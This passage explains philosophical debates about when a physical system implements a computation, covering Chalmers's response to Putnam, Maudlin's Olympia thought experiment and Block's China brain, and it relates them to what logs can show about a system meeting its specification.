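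Chalmers then shows that a small change almost rescues Putnam's result. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is any part that stays where it is set. With the dial at 1, the clock's states stand for the actual run; with the dial at 2, they stand for a run that begins in a state the first run missed, and so on until the runs cover every state. This makes all the required conditionals true. Chalmers accepts this result and concludes that machines without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because each of their states has only one possible successor.

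Inputs allow a machine's behaviour to branch, but they don't completely solve the problem. Suppose one machine always outputs zero, while another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. Chalmers shows that the first also implements the second if it has a dial and keeps a record of every input. The record gives each history of inputs its own physical state, and the mapping can assign that state to whatever state the prime-tester would be in after the same inputs.

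Chalmers therefore requires the parts to match too. In a *combinatorial state automaton*, a state is a list of values, and each value's successor depends on the others. A physical system implements one only if each item on the list has its own region of the system and every combination of values would lead to the right successors. An ordinary rock has no parts that meet these conditions. To implement the three-node network, a system needs separate parts for A, B and C, and C must output 18 if A and B both send 3, even if they never do.

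This definition still admits some strange cases. If every part recorded what all the parts contained, a suitable mapping would exist for any automaton. But a system with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks such a system should not count, but leaves the exact reason to later work. The definition may also be too strict, since it could exclude computers with virtual memory, which move values from one place to another.

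These exotic cases don't matter for checking an accelerator, and Chalmers's main requirement agrees with how engineers ordinarily use the word "implement". A pocket calculator with a broken 7 key doesn't implement arithmetic, even if its owner only typed 2 + 2. A log provides only a trace, so on this account it can refute the claim that a node implements its specification but cannot establish it. Evidence for the transitions missing from the log has to come from tests, from the weights and code, or from knowledge of how the parts work.

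A run with the right transitions may still fit more than one specification. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0. An engineer can settle this by writing the encoding into the specification, but a brain comes with no such specification. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* examines whether a theory of implementation can avoid cases in which one system implements several automata at once. Shagrir had argued in an earlier paper that such cases undermine the idea that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts that one object may implement two automata of the right kind, and would then expect two minds.

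### Maudlin's idle machinery

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers by defending a weaker result than Putnam's: over a limited time, every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run. As the title suggests, Bishop denies that transitions which never happen can make the difference. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already turned this doubt into a detailed argument. Maudlin considers three claims:

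- *Sufficiency.* For any experience, such as a toothache, there is some program and some input such that every machine running the one on the other has that experience.
- *Necessity.* A system has experiences only if it is carrying out a nontrivial computation.
- *Supervenience.* What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period.

A computationalist needs the first two, and the third seems hard to deny. Maudlin describes a machine for which they cannot all be true.

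The construction starts with Klara, a computer that runs the toothache program and keeps its data in a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara uses them and builds an arm that travels along the row once, filling and emptying the same troughs at the same steps. The arm in effect plays back a log of Klara's run. Its movements don't depend on what the troughs contain, so it isn't computing anything of interest.

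Maudlin then puts a float in every trough and connects each float by a chain to its own copy of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy still. If a trough's contents differed from the recorded value, its float would move, pull out the block and stop the arm, and that copy of Klara would complete the program correctly. The assembly, called Olympia, therefore responds correctly to every possible input and counts as running the program. But on the recorded input, no float moves and all the copies stay still.

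The sufficiency claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the necessity claim implies that the arm alone does not. But the physical activity is the same with and without the motionless copies, so the supervenience claim implies that the experience is the same.

Two variations make the conflict clearer. In one, somebody hangs a piece of metal between the gears of each copy without touching them. The copies would now jam if a float released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and the toothache should disappear. In the other, the chains slowly rust until they are too weak to pull out the blocks. The toothache should then stop, although nothing that moves has changed.

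Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer computationalists who might say that a difference in what *would* happen is itself a difference in physical activity. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though a harder push would now send it elsewhere.

The example is convincing about the ball's motion, but some facts about a system do depend on its idle parts. A car with a cut brake line is unsafe even while it drives along an empty road just as a safe car would. Maudlin finds it plausible that intelligence depends on what a system would do, but not that a toothache does, because a toothache happens entirely at a particular time. A computationalist can consistently hold that pain consists partly in what it would make the system do, but must then accept that rust on a slack chain can end a toothache by changing what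 the system would do.

Hardcastle replies in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing something with the actual computation, and that a computational theory of consciousness remains possible. Chalmers says in a note that Maudlin's argument needs a thorough treatment of its own. Requiring separate parts doesn't obviously answer Maudlin's argument, because a builder could give every part its own arm and its own idle backup. Maudlin concludes only that running a program isn't enough for consciousness. A silicon brain might well be conscious, and computational structure might be necessary for consciousness, but the physical activity itself would also have to support the conditionals, as Maudlin thinks it does in a brain.

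Maudlin gives an example very close to a message log. Suppose scientists can record every neuron in a brain, and two recordings of the same person match exactly. They would surely infer that the person had the same experience both times. But if somebody had cut an unused connection between the recordings, a computationalist would have to consider that the person might have been unconscious the second time. A complete record of the activity would therefore be enough to show that two experiences were the same for someone who accepts the supervenience claim, but not for someone who rejects it.

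### A nation acting as neurons

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a network whose nodes are people. Each person in China acts as one neuron and passes signals to others by two-way radio, and together they control an artificial body. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had used a similar idea in his 1961 story "The Game", in which a crowd follows simple rules and together translates a sentence that none of them understands. Both thought such an arrangement would have no mind.

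This network differs from a rock that computes only under a clever mapping, because each person is a separate part and would respond correctly to signals that never came. It also needs no large stock of idle machinery. Inspectors could test people on their rules, seal a log of every radio call and replay it. Suppose they proved that everyone had followed the rules and would have done so on any input. A *functionalist*, who thinks that mental states depend on how a system's parts work together, could take this as proof that the nation has a mind. Daniel Dennett thinks it would have one. Block could accept the same proof and reply that the nation behaves like a person without feeling anything.

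Philosophers disagree about what such an organisation is sufficient for, and a better log would add no evidence on that question. John Searle, whom Maudlin quotes, expected the mind to depend on biochemistry as lactation does. Maudlin gives no weight to the feeling that strange materials can't be conscious, because it is just as hard to understand how pulses along neurons produce a toothache as how pulses of water in pipes might. Chalmers, who is much more hopeful about computation, calls the account of implementation the easy half, and the harder half is to show that minds arise from the properties that a computational description captures.
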